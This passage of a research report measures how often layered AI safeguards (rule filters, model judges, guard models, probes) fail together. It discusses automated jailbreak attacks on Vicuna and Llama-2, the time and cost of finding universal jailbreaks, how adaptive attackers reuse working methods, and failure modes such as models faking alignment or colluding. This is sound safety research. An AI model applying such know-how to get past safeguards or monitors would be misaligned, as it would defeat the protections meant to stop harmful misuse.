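The last figure is the closest to a stack in which any layer can block a request. All 15 models failed together on 1.6% of questions, compared with 9.5% for the best model alone, so the other 14 helped. But if the models' errors had been independent, the joint failure rate would have been about six in a million, even if each of those 14 had been wrong half the time. The 1.6% figure slightly understates how often none of the models knew the answer, because a model can guess a multiple-choice answer correctly.

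None of these studies tested safety layers. The models were answering questions rather than judging requests, and a legal exam does not contain requests disguised to get past a filter. The results make it doubtful that layers from different vendors fail independently, but they don't provide a value of phi to use in place of that assumption.

### Seven alignment techniques compared

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai look for shared weaknesses in the methods that developers use, or might use, to make a model safe in the first place. They chose seven techniques:

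- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- **Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF)** uses another model's ratings, based on written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation** trains a capable model under a less capable supervisor.
- **Debate** has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering** finds and alters the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty.
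- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals.
- **Iterated amplification** has a person split a task among weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger one on the combined result.

They then listed seven failure modes, defined as conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. For each of the 49 pairs of technique and failure mode, they used published research and their own reasoning to judge whether the condition could defeat the technique.

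| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | Iterated amplification |
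| AI systems collude with one another | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging an output is not much easier than producing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Models generalise from safety training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | None |

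Three of the entries are unclear because the paper's summary table and text disagree. The text describes extreme capabilities as a failure mode for Scientist AI. It also says iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, although the table marks it as prone to neither.

The three techniques that are easiest to add to current training, RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation, share five failure modes. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have exactly the same six. Using all three together would therefore protect much less than using three techniques that fail in different ways.

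Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid many of these problems but are much more expensive or reduce performance much more. Of the remaining options, debate and representation engineering complement each other best, since the only failure mode they clearly share is dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them, but say it is still unclear whether debate works in practice.

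The comparison is a conceptual judgement with no measured failure rates, and Dung and Mai describe it as exploratory. Without those rates, the table can't show how much a shared condition increases joint failures. For example, if a condition has a 10% chance of arising and two techniques each fail 1% of the time without it, the result depends on how often they fail when it holds. If each then fails half the time, both fail together about seven times as often as the product rule predicts. If each then fails only 5% of the time, they fail together less than twice as often as predicted.

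Dung and Mai's analysis also leaves out monitoring, safety evaluations and other measures that work even when a model is imperfectly aligned. Its results therefore apply mainly to the model's trained behaviour, which is one safety layer in a deployed system. Dung and Mai consider the excluded measures promising partly because they work so differently.

Safety techniques could fail together on a model that pretends to be aligned, and this is harder to test for than shared failures on hard requests. A tester can include disguised prompts in a sample and count how many get past two layers. But if today's models do not pretend to be aligned, no sample of requests to them will show how many techniques would fail together on a model that did.

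## How independent have AI safety layers proved to be?

Safety layers that work in the same way miss many of the same cases, while layers that work differently came close to independence in one test. In that test, which involved no attacks on the layers, two language models acting as judges both missed a dangerous action almost five times as often as they would have if their misses were independent. A set of fixed rules and a language-model judge both missed an action about as often as independence predicts. In a second study, researchers attacked the safeguards and found most of them vulnerable on largely the same requests, but much of this overlap existed before the researchers added any safeguard.

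### Rules and model judges on the same actions

Yang developed the rule layer in the test, which matches commands against written patterns, and compared it with four language models acting as judges. The judges were Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models and one model from OpenAI. Every layer judged the same 1,119 agent actions (commands and pieces of code). Of these, 560 were labeled as actions to block, 379 as harmless, and 180 as needing only a warning. The study left the warning cases out of its error counts.

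The table gives the results for some of the pairs. An action counts as stopped if the layer blocked it or sent it to a human reviewer.

| Pair | Missed by each layer | Joint misses predicted by the product rule | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 59 and 59 | 6.2 | 29 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 59 and 95 | 10.0 | 49 |
| OpenAI judge and Opus | 8 and 59 | 0.8 | 6 |
| Rules and Haiku | 75 and 59 | 7.9 | 9 |
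| Rules and Opus | 75 and 59 | 7.9 | 7 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 75 and 95 | 12.7 | 10 |

Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the dangerous actions would have gotten past both models, but 5.2% did. Opus stopped 89% of dangerous actions overall, but only 30 of the 59 (51%) that Haiku missed.

The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions. They stopped 52 of the 59 that Opus missed (88%), about the same as their overall rate of 87%. Together, the rules and Opus missed 1.3%, compared with the 1.4% expected from multiplying their separate miss rates.

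The miss correlation (phi) was between 0.15 and 0.60 for the six pairs of judges, and all six correlations were statistically significant. For the four pairs that matched the rules with a judge, it was between −0.04 and 0.04, and none was significant.

Using judges from different companies did little to make their misses independent. Yang later tested a fifth judge, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on 431 of the dangerous actions. Its misses correlated with those of the other four judges about as strongly as the four judges' misses correlated with one another. The correlation between its misses and those of the rules was only 0.06.

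### Counting equivalent layers

Phi is hard to interpret as a benefit, so Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of equivalent layers. This is the number of independent layers, each with the stack's average miss rate, that would miss the same share of demands:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / average of ln(each layer's miss rate)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For Haiku and Opus, which have the same miss rate:

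ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054) = −2.96 / −2.25 = 1.32

Two independent layers would score 2. The second judge therefore added about a third of what an independent layer of the same quality would add. The results for all the pairs depend slightly on whether an escalation to a reviewer counts as a stop:

| Pairs | Escalations count as stopped | Escalations count as missed |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 1.21 to 1.57 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
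| Rules and one judge | 1.80 to 2.13 | 1.86 to 2.09 |

When two layers have very different miss rates, the count is high even if their misses overlap completely. The OpenAI judge missed 8 actions and Opus missed 59, so they could share at most 8 misses, and the pair's count could not fall below 1.31. Its actual count of 1.40 is higher than the 1.32 for Haiku and Opus, even though Opus stopped only 2 of the 8 actions that the OpenAI judge missed.

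Any pair that includes a very weak layer scores close to 2, whichever dangerous actions that layer catches. A second set of rules in the study missed 86% of the dangerous actions. Its pairs with the judges scored 1.91 to 1.97, but the lowest possible scores were 1.83 to 1.88. The human testers in Anthropic's permission study also missed 86% of dangerous commands. By the same formula, they and auto mode would score 1.92, even though the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. A count of equivalent layers is therefore meaningful only alongside its lowest possible value.

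The effective number of layers also depends on the miss rates, even when phi stays the same. With a phi of 0.4, two layers that each miss 10% of demands count as 1.34 layers, and two that each miss 1% count as 1.20. If a deployer's judges are better than the ones in this study, a pair of them may not count as 1.3 layers.

### Rules that meet unfamiliar cases

The 1,119 actions came from three collections. One covered cloud services, user identities and automated software builds, which the rules had not been written for. The rules missed 46 of the 87 dangerous actions in that collection (52.9%), compared with about 6% in each of the other two.

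Independence helps much less when one layer is weak. If rules that miss 52.9% of demands are paired with a judge that misses 10.5%, and their misses are independent, the pair misses 5.6%. That is slightly worse than Haiku and Opus, whose misses are correlated. When escalations counted as missed, stacks of rules and a judge beat stacks of two judges in all 12 of Yang's comparisons in the largest collection, but in only one of 12 in the unfamiliar collection.

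Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own miss rate by 20%, but no combination of rules and judges stopped more actions than before. The judges already caught every action that the new rules caught.

Improving the rules made them look less independent of Sonnet. In the unfamiliar collection, phi between the two rose from 0.18 to 0.27 because the rules missed fewer actions overall but still missed the same three that Sonnet missed. A team that measures only its own layer would report progress, although the deployer would be no safer. To find rules that make the whole stack safer, the team would have to start from the actions that the judges miss.

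The difference in independence between rule-judge pairs and judge-judge pairs was smaller on another team's data. Yang ran the rules and three Anthropic judges on a public set of risky commands, and every layer did badly. Of the 558 commands that all the judges assessed, the rules missed 431 and the judges each missed between 336 and 407, counting escalations as misses. On a scale where 0 is the minimum count for a pair and 1 is independence, the rules and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on the main data. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. The near-independence of rules and judges in the main test therefore depends partly on the cases it used.

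### Escalations and changing model versions

Five conclusions in the study changed depending on whether escalations counted as stops, because the OpenAI judge escalated far more often than any other layer. When escalations counted as stops, all three Anthropic judges missed the same 26 actions. The OpenAI judge appeared to stop 21 of these, but 8 of the 21 were escalations, which would offer no protection in a stack without a reviewer. The OpenAI judge also seemed less correlated with the Anthropic judges than they were with one another, but this gap halved when escalations counted as misses.

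The rules rarely escalated, so their contribution is easier to see under the stricter count. Of the 560 dangerous actions, 19 got past all four judges, and the rules stopped 17 of those.

Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for every batch of actions, but the older Opus 4.8 judged 50 of the 112. The switch followed a refusal in 12 of those batches, and in 36 the only sign of it was a log field naming the model. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the unfamiliar collection but only 32% of those in one of the others, so comparing Opus's results across the collections would partly mean comparing two models.

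Yang had planned to use only the version that answered most batches. That would have left 279 of the 560 dangerous actions with verdicts from every layer, so Yang abandoned the plan and disclosed the change. The rules' misses were close to uncorrelated with those of both versions. A deployer can also mix model versions in this way if its stack calls a model by a general name and the provider changes what that name refers to.

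The counts of equivalent layers barely changed in a further run with fixed model versions, although the numbers of errors changed a lot. In the main run, Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions and wrongly stopped 4 of the 379 harmless ones, while Sonnet 4.6 in the later run missed 21 and wrongly stopped 76. Even the same recorded version of Opus missed 48 in an earlier run and 72 in the later one. With escalations counted as misses, pairs of judges counted as 1.20 to 1.37 equivalent layers, and rules with a judge counted as 1.88 to 2.18. The overlap between two layers' misses may therefore carry over from one test to another better than their miss rates do, though both of these runs used the same actions.

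### Why the test did not establish independence

When a correlation is not statistically significant, the true correlation may be zero, or the sample may be too small to detect it. Yang therefore ran an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out any correlation large enough to matter.

The test used the odds ratio, which would be 1 if the two layers missed actions independently. Of the 75 actions the rules missed, Opus missed 7 and stopped 68. Of the 485 actions the rules stopped, Opus missed 52 and stopped 433. The odds ratio is therefore (7/68) / (52/433), or 0.86. To pass, the whole 90% confidence interval had to lie between 0.5 and 2. The interval for the rules and Opus ran from 0.37 to 1.79, so the pair did not pass.

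None of the four pairs passed. Three had too few joint misses to pass even if the measured ratio had been exactly 1. All four met Yang's looser standard, a phi below 0.30. A pair of judges whose misses were clearly correlated also met it, so meeting that standard is not evidence of independence.

The rules and Opus both missed seven of the 560 cases, which gives a 95% interval of 0.5% to 2.6% for their joint miss rate. The product rule's estimate of 1.4% is in the middle of that interval, but the true rate could be almost twice as high. An estimate made by multiplying these two miss rates should include at least that much uncertainty. The uncertainty would be greater for a single collection, because the difference between the two kinds of pair is clear only when all three collections are combined.

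### Three meanings of shared failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied the seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B whose false refusals the opening section described, and repeated the study on Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model of similar age that refuses more readily. The safeguards were:

- two filters that look for unusual text
- a guard model, which is a separate model that classifies prompts and answers as safe or harmful
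- two probes, which are small classifiers that read the main model's internal activity
- an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse
- a voting method that gives the model several altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority of its responses

An automated attack searched for prompts that would produce harmful answers on 100 behaviours, each of which is one harmful thing to ask for. It ran separately against each safeguard and adapted to it. This makes "the two safeguards failed together" ambiguous, because they may never have faced the same prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities:

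| Quantity | How to measure it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability by behaviour | Attack each safeguard separately and compare the behaviours on which the attacks succeed | Whether an attacker can get the same harmful answers past each safeguard, using different prompts if necessary |
| Shared failure on one input | Give both safeguards the same prompts | Whether one prompt gets past both, which is what the joint miss rate requires |
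| Success against the assembled stack | Attack all the safeguards while they run together | What the deployer faces |

Two filters can be vulnerable on the same harmful behaviour but to different prompts. Suppose one prompt gets a harmful answer past filter A and another gets it past filter B. If each filter stops the prompt that beats the other, a stack of both filters stops both prompts. A third prompt may still get past the stack, but attacks on each filter separately aren't designed to find it.

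### The correlation that exists without safeguards

Against Vicuna with no safeguards, the attack succeeded on 74% of behaviours. The guard model reduced this to 3% and the voting method to 65%. With any of the other five safeguards, the rate was between 72% and 75%.

Among the six safeguards other than the guard model, correlations between pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Similar correlations can arise without shared blind spots, because separate attacks tend to succeed on the same behaviours even when no safeguard is in place. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack three times against the model with no safeguard, the average correlation between runs was 0.620.

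No pair of safeguards clearly exceeded this baseline. Five pairs were above it by at most 0.026, which is small compared with the range of the three baseline estimates (0.564 to 0.658) and the typical width of a pair's confidence interval (0.34). The safeguards do not fail independently, but the experiment provides no evidence that any particular combination is responsible.

The number of runs affected this result. After two runs, no pair was above the baseline, but the third run lowered the baseline enough to put five pairs above it. On Llama-2, the attack succeeded on only about 15 behaviours, so a few changes could shift the correlation a long way. The three estimates of the baseline there were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17, which made the comparison too uncertain to use.

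The pairs that included the guard model had correlations (phi) of only 0.01 to 0.11, but these low values are not evidence of either independence or dependence. The attack got past the guard model on just 3% of behaviours and past one of the text filters on 72%, and at those rates phi cannot exceed 0.11. This pair reached that limit, which means the attack beat the filter on every behaviour where it beat the guard model. However, the attack beat the guard model in only nine of 300 attempts, and this much overlap would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

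### Safeguards that face the same prompts

To measure how often the safeguards failed on the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final prompts from the separate attacks and gave each one to every safeguard and to the unprotected model.

The failures of two safeguards, a text filter and a probe, had a correlation of 1.0, the highest possible. They failed together only because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts, so the model's own answer went through every time. Two other safeguards blocked 7 and 30 prompts, so four of the seven safeguards left the outcome almost unchanged. The researchers could see this only because they had also tested the model with no safeguard.

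A safeguard can also block many prompts and still prevent little harm. On Llama-2, one of the probes blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway, so the outcomes with and without the probe had a correlation of 0.965. A deployer that counted those blocks would credit the probe with stopping 64% of attacks.

### The assembled stack

With the guard model included, attacks on the full stack around Vicuna succeeded too rarely for the experiment to distinguish between predictions. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also attacked a stack of the other six safeguards. They predicted its failure rate by counting the behaviours on which the separate attacks had beaten all six.

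| Estimate for the six safeguards on Vicuna | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Product of the six separate success rates | 14% |
| Behaviours on which all six separate attacks succeeded | 47% |
| Attack on the assembled stack | 57% |
| Attack on the strongest of the six alone | 65% |

Multiplying the six success rates gives a figure that is far too low, mainly because each rate already includes the effect of the model's own refusals, so the product counts those refusals six times. A deployer can make this mistake with any published results in which each safeguard was tested on a complete model.

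Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to interactions between the safeguards, since some of them change what the others receive. Randomness in the attack may explain much of it. Two runs against the unprotected model each succeed on 74% of behaviours, but with a correlation of 0.62 they both succeed on only about 67%:

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.667

Counting the behaviours on which several separate attacks all succeed therefore underestimates the attack success rate, even when the safeguards do nothing. For example, the two text filters hardly ever acted on these prompts, yet this method predicted a success rate of 65% against the pair, while the direct attack succeeded on 72% of behaviours. Whatever the cause, the estimate from separate tests was too low wherever the experiment had enough data to check it.

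On Llama-2, the six safeguards together let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with a prediction of 1.3%, while the strongest safeguard alone let through 5.3%. The full stack with the guard model stopped all 300 attacks. By the rule of three, this result is consistent with a true success rate for attacks of up to 1%, or up to 3% if the three attempts on each behaviour always had the same outcome.

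### A second kind of attack

The guard model no longer looked like the only safeguard worth keeping when Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment with a different attack, in which a language model wrote and revised the prompts. This attack tried about 24 candidate prompts per behaviour, compared with about 720 in the first.

| Safeguard on Vicuna | First attack succeeded | Second attack succeeded |
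|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |
| Voting method | 65% | 19% |

The second attack succeeded less often than the first against everything except the guard model, where its success rate was six times higher. Extra search effort cannot explain that increase, because the second attack used only a thirtieth as much. Its 19% success rate against the guard model was barely below the 22% against a model with no safeguard. The instruction that encourages refusal, which had been useless against the first attack, cut the second attack's success rate to 7%.

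The finding about pairs held for the second attack, where only one pair exceeded the baseline of 0.296, by 0.030. But a deployer that had tested only the first attack would have used a 3% miss rate for the guard model in the product rule and removed the safeguard that worked best against the second attack.

### Difficult cases or a shared weakness?

Two layers may miss the same case because it is difficult, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, or because they share a specific weakness. The cause matters to a deployer choosing a new layer. Replacing one of two judges with a different kind of layer can remove a shared weakness that only judges have, but it may not help with cases that are hard for every kind of layer.

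Alotaibi and Ahmed measured each behaviour's difficulty by how often the attack succeeded on it with no safeguard present. Once they controlled for difficulty, the average correlation between the six weaker safeguards fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. They also fitted a statistical model in which the safeguards have only the difficulty of the behaviours in common. It predicted a correlation of 0.487, 83% of the measured value. With the first method, difficulty explained 48% of the correlation under the second attack and 34% on Llama-2.

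Yang had no equivalent of an unprotected model, so the difficulty of an action had to be inferred from how many of the other layers missed it. For pairs of judges, difficulty explained 54% to 62% of the excess joint misses when it was measured using only the other two judges, and 32% to 48% when the rules were included as well.

The shares differ because the method cannot distinguish a hard action from one that all the judges overlook for the same reason. If four judges share a blind spot, two of them will miss the action and so will the other two, so it will look hard. Adding the rules weakens the measure because what the rules miss is a poor guide to what judges find hard. Yang concludes that the data cannot determine the share.

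A more direct test was whether disguised commands fooled all the judges in the same way. If they did, pairs of judges should have missed these commands together more often than other actions of similar difficulty; in fact, they did so less often. The evidence is thin, since no pair missed more than three of the most heavily disguised commands together, but it doesn't support disguise as the common cause of the judges' shared misses.

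A deployer can measure the joint miss rate without knowing why the layers fail, but the reason affects how far the result can be applied elsewhere. If the layers fail together mainly because some requests are hard, the correlation between their failures will change whenever the mix of easy and hard requests changes.

### How the two studies fit together

At first sight, the studies disagree about layers that work differently. Yang found almost no correlation between rules and judges, and Alotaibi and Ahmed found correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6 between safeguards as different as a text filter and a probe. But they measured different things:

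| | Yang | Alotaibi and Ahmed |
|---|---|---|
| A miss | The layer allows a dangerous action | The attack gets a harmful answer from the protected model |
| What the layers face | The same 560 actions | The same 100 behaviours, but usually different prompts |
| Attacker | None | Automated, and adapts to each safeguard |
| Value of phi when the layers share no weakness | 0 if all cases are equally hard | 0.620 for the first attack on Vicuna |

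Yang's result concerns layers failing together on the same input, whereas the correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 measure whether safeguards are vulnerable to the same harmful behaviours. Those correlations largely reflect which harmful requests Vicuna will answer at all. Yang's test had no main model that could refuse, so no similar effect could raise its correlation. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested safeguards on the same inputs, but most of the safeguards barely acted, so that part of their study could not show whether working safeguards fail independently.

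The results are therefore compatible. For familiar kinds of accidental or ordinary harmful actions, the product rule was roughly right when rules were combined with a judge, but much too optimistic when two judges were combined. Nobody attacked Yang's rules, so their near-zero correlation with the judges cannot be used to estimate the reliability of a stack that faces deliberate misuse.

Yang also presents earlier measurements from *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (2026) as independent support for the correlation between judges. That paper reported correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 for a stack of seven safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed are two of its four authors, and the seven safeguards match those in their later paper. In the later paper, they acknowledge that an earlier version described safeguards as failing "on the same inputs" when the inputs were different, and that some of its attacks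 shared the same random choices, which made the safeguards look more alike than they were. The 2026 paper is almost certainly that earlier version, so its correlations should not count as a separate confirmation of Yang's result.

### Measurements on other models

Evidence from outside safety supports the finding about judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

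9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

This count differs from Yang's. It measures how much a majority vote gains from extra voters, but a safety stack usually needs only one layer to flag a problem. The rate at which all the models fail together is more relevant to a stack. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independence would predict fewer than one. Applying Yang's formula to the nine error rates gives about 2.6 equivalent layers.

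Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 people disagreed about each answer. Difficulty explained only 7% to about a third of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, depending on the questions and how finely the analysis divided them by difficulty. Evidently, many models can get the same question wrong even when people find it easy. This is consistent with the problem in Yang's study, where a blind spot shared by all models would look like difficulty.

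Better models may increase the overlap in what safety layers miss. According to *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026), weak models used to monitor other AI systems differ most in what they miss, and their misses become more alike as the models improve.

Combining different kinds of layer has also shown some benefit in a commercial system. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe of the main model's internal activity and a separate classifier seemed to detect different signs of harm, and that using both could be more robust than using either alone. They based this on a fixed collection of attacks, whereas the probes around Vicuna faced prompts that the first attack had optimised against them, and blocked none.

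The same team found that when one classifier read the prompt and another read the answer, some attacks got past both because the harmful meaning was clear only from the two texts together. A single classifier that read the whole exchange allowed 2 high-risk attacks in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the two separate classifiers. The single classifier's rate was less than half as high, but with so few successful attacks, a difference at least this large in its favour would occur about a quarter of the time if the two designs were equally strong.

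## What happens to the estimate when an attacker adapts?

A miss rate measured on a fixed set of cases applies only while the mix of cases stays the same. An adaptive attacker changes the mix by dropping the kinds of request that fail and repeating the kinds that succeed.

In the earlier example of 900 plain requests and 100 disguised ones, each of the two layers missed 10% of requests, and 4.2% got past both. If attackers learn that disguise works and send only disguised requests, each layer misses 64% and 41% get past both, although neither layer has changed. The miss correlation falls from 0.36 to zero because all the requests are now equally hard, so a deployer that watched only the correlation would think its stack had improved.

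One automated attack beat the guard model around Vicuna on 3% of behaviours and another beat it on 19%, so a measured rate can change a lot with the attack. Developers still use fixed test sets because they make it easy to compare versions. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The miss rate for refusals on that set therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI also checks that jailbreaks from earlier tests no longer work. Both checks cover attacks that the company already has, and an attacker will look for others.

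### Success over many attempts

Suppose each attempt gets past the stack with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

For the three-layer stack in the opening section, which has a joint miss rate of 0.0005, the chance of at least one success is 5% after 100 attempts, 39% after 1,000 and 92% after 5,000. The first success takes 2,000 attempts on average.

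Real attempts are not independent, and some are better than others. Suppose only one attack method in 100 can get past every safety layer, and it works on 5% of attempts. An attempt with a randomly chosen method succeeds 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 of the time. But someone who picks one method at random and repeats it 1,000 times has only a 1% chance of ever succeeding, because the other 99 methods never work.

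An attacker who tries a different method each time has the 39% chance that the formula gives. After the first success, they know which method to keep. By the formula, ten harmful answers would take 20,000 attempts on average. An attacker who keeps the working method needs about 2,000 attempts for the first answer and 20 for each of the other nine, or 2,180 in total.

The attacker's skill also matters. The research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models with a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an expert attacker could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some of the models. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

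### Effort as a measure

A tester can measure how much effort a successful attack takes instead of what share of attempts succeed. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, suggest measuring the average time to the first successful intrusion. They choose the first because attackers who find a hole may exploit it intensively until someone closes it, so later intrusions follow a different pattern.

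Littlewood and Strigini also answer engineers who doubt that probability applies to deliberate attacks. Attackers act on purpose, but they have incomplete knowledge of the system, and its owner does not know how they will behave or when one will next succeed. Probability can describe the uncertainty on both sides. They accept that the amount of data depends on the kind of attack. Vandalism by large crowds leaves enough records for a forecast, while a single attack by a hostile government leaves almost none.

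The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) reports how long the institute's experts need to find a universal jailbreak. They found one in every system they tested. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives further figures from the institute, and The Decoder reports the institute's 2026 result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| System | Harmful requests | Time to find a universal jailbreak |
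|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading systems, 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Later of the two, released six months afterwards | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
| Comparison across subjects, 2025 | Biological misuse | 5 hours |
| Comparison across subjects, 2025 | Other harmful content | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyber misuse | 6 hours |

The first two rows show a rise of about fortyfold, which is the institute's main evidence of progress. In the earlier test, the expert found and applied a publicly known vulnerability, while the later test required a new jailbreak. The institute does not name the systems, so part of the rise may be due to differences between developers.

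Each figure also appears to come from a single successful search, so it could be far from the average search time. If search times follow an exponential distribution, as equipment failure times often do, one search of seven hours is consistent with an average from two hours to about 280. The fortyfold rise would be barely large enough to rule out no change in the average.

The six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 is not part of the trend because it concerns a different subject. OpenAI updated the safeguards after the test, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final version worked.

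The effort an attack takes also varies with the type of access. Davies reports that open-weight systems, whose weights anyone can download, were 15 times easier to break. More capable models are not necessarily harder to attack. In data from a public attack competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that capability benchmark scores explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance. A deployer therefore needs to estimate the effort for its own model, subject and type of access.

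FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker using its toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after several hundred thousand prompts across the four models, and it estimates that finding one with the toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

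That last figure is a lower limit, just as a test without misses gives only an upper limit on the miss rate. It applies to one toolkit, from which FAR.AI deliberately withheld some attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also cautions that the costs are not market prices. Someone who buys or copies a working jailbreak may pay far less than the person who found it.

### Detection, bans and patches

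Effort matters more when the attacker has limited time. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability q, gets the attacker's account banned with probability d, and otherwise lets the attacker try again. The chance of succeeding before a ban is:

q / (q + d)

With q = 0.0005 and d = 0.01, this is 4.8%. Without bans, a patient attacker would eventually succeed.

The protection weakens if the attacker can open new accounts. The chance of at least one success rises to 39% with ten accounts and 91% with 50. Identity checks help by making replacement accounts harder to get.

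The formula also assumes that every attempt carries the same risk of a ban. If bans depend on what the classifiers flag, an attacker who disguises requests well enough to evade the classifiers also evades account enforcement. This is a common-cause failure, and a deployer can reduce it by also checking for signs of misuse that do not depend on those classifiers.

A company can also leave an account open but have the model refuse a broader range of the user's requests. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes training the model to do this for users flagged as potentially high risk. The miss rate for the same request can then depend on what the user did before.

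Patching limits how long a discovery remains useful. If working jailbreaks appear at a steady rate and do not overlap:

share of time exposed = jailbreaks per year × average days until patched / 365

Six jailbreaks a year that each last ten days leave the system exposed for 16% of the year. Patching each within a day would reduce this to 1.6%. Exposure begins when someone first uses the jailbreak, so a method that its finder keeps secret may last much longer than the developer's records suggest. Developers cannot patch copies of an open-weight model that other people have already downloaded.

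### A safety case for misuse safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could use hours of effort to estimate expected harm. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The paper's example concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

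1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. A red team tries to get the protected assistant to answer them. Each answer receives a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as an unprotected model would give.
3. The developer records how many requests each tester fulfils over time. Testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have lost one and adds a time penalty. A second red team determines the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks.
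4. The developer combines and extrapolates the results to estimate E(r), the time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests.
5. Experts estimate how many novices make an attempt each year, how long they persist, how much damage a success does, and how the chance of success grows with time. They make the last estimate twice, once with no assistant and once with an unprotected one.
6. A model turns these estimates into the expected harm that the protected assistant adds each year, which the developer compares with a threshold.

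The red-team results enter at the last step. If a novice makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days with an unprotected assistant. With safeguards, the novice needs E(r) longer to reach the same chance of success:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

yearly harm = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The average is over the different lengths of time that novices are willing to spend. The developer calculates the yearly harm with the protected assistant and subtracts the harm expected with no assistant. (The paper's printed formula for the second quantity uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake.)

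Here is an invented example in which the safeguards triple the time that any amount of progress takes:

| Time a novice will spend | Share of novices | Success with no assistant | Success with unprotected assistant | Success with protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.2% | 4% | 1% |
| 12 months | 10% | 2% | 20% | 6% |
| Average | | 0.26% | 3.8% | 0.9% |

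With ten attempts a year, the protected assistant adds 10 × (0.9% − 0.26%) = 0.064 successful attacks a year, compared with 0.354 for the unprotected one. If each success killed 100 people, the protected assistant would add 6.4 expected deaths a year, and the developer would have to show that this was within its threshold.

The method avoids much of the trouble with the product rule. Testers attack the refusals and classifiers together, so nobody has to multiply separate miss rates or estimate phi. Only bans, and in some versions patching, need separate tests.

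Under the safety case, the red team keeps searching after release, including on social media and black markets, and the developer promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. In their example, the risk took three months to reach the threshold because novices still needed time to complete an attack.

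### Where the safety case is weakest

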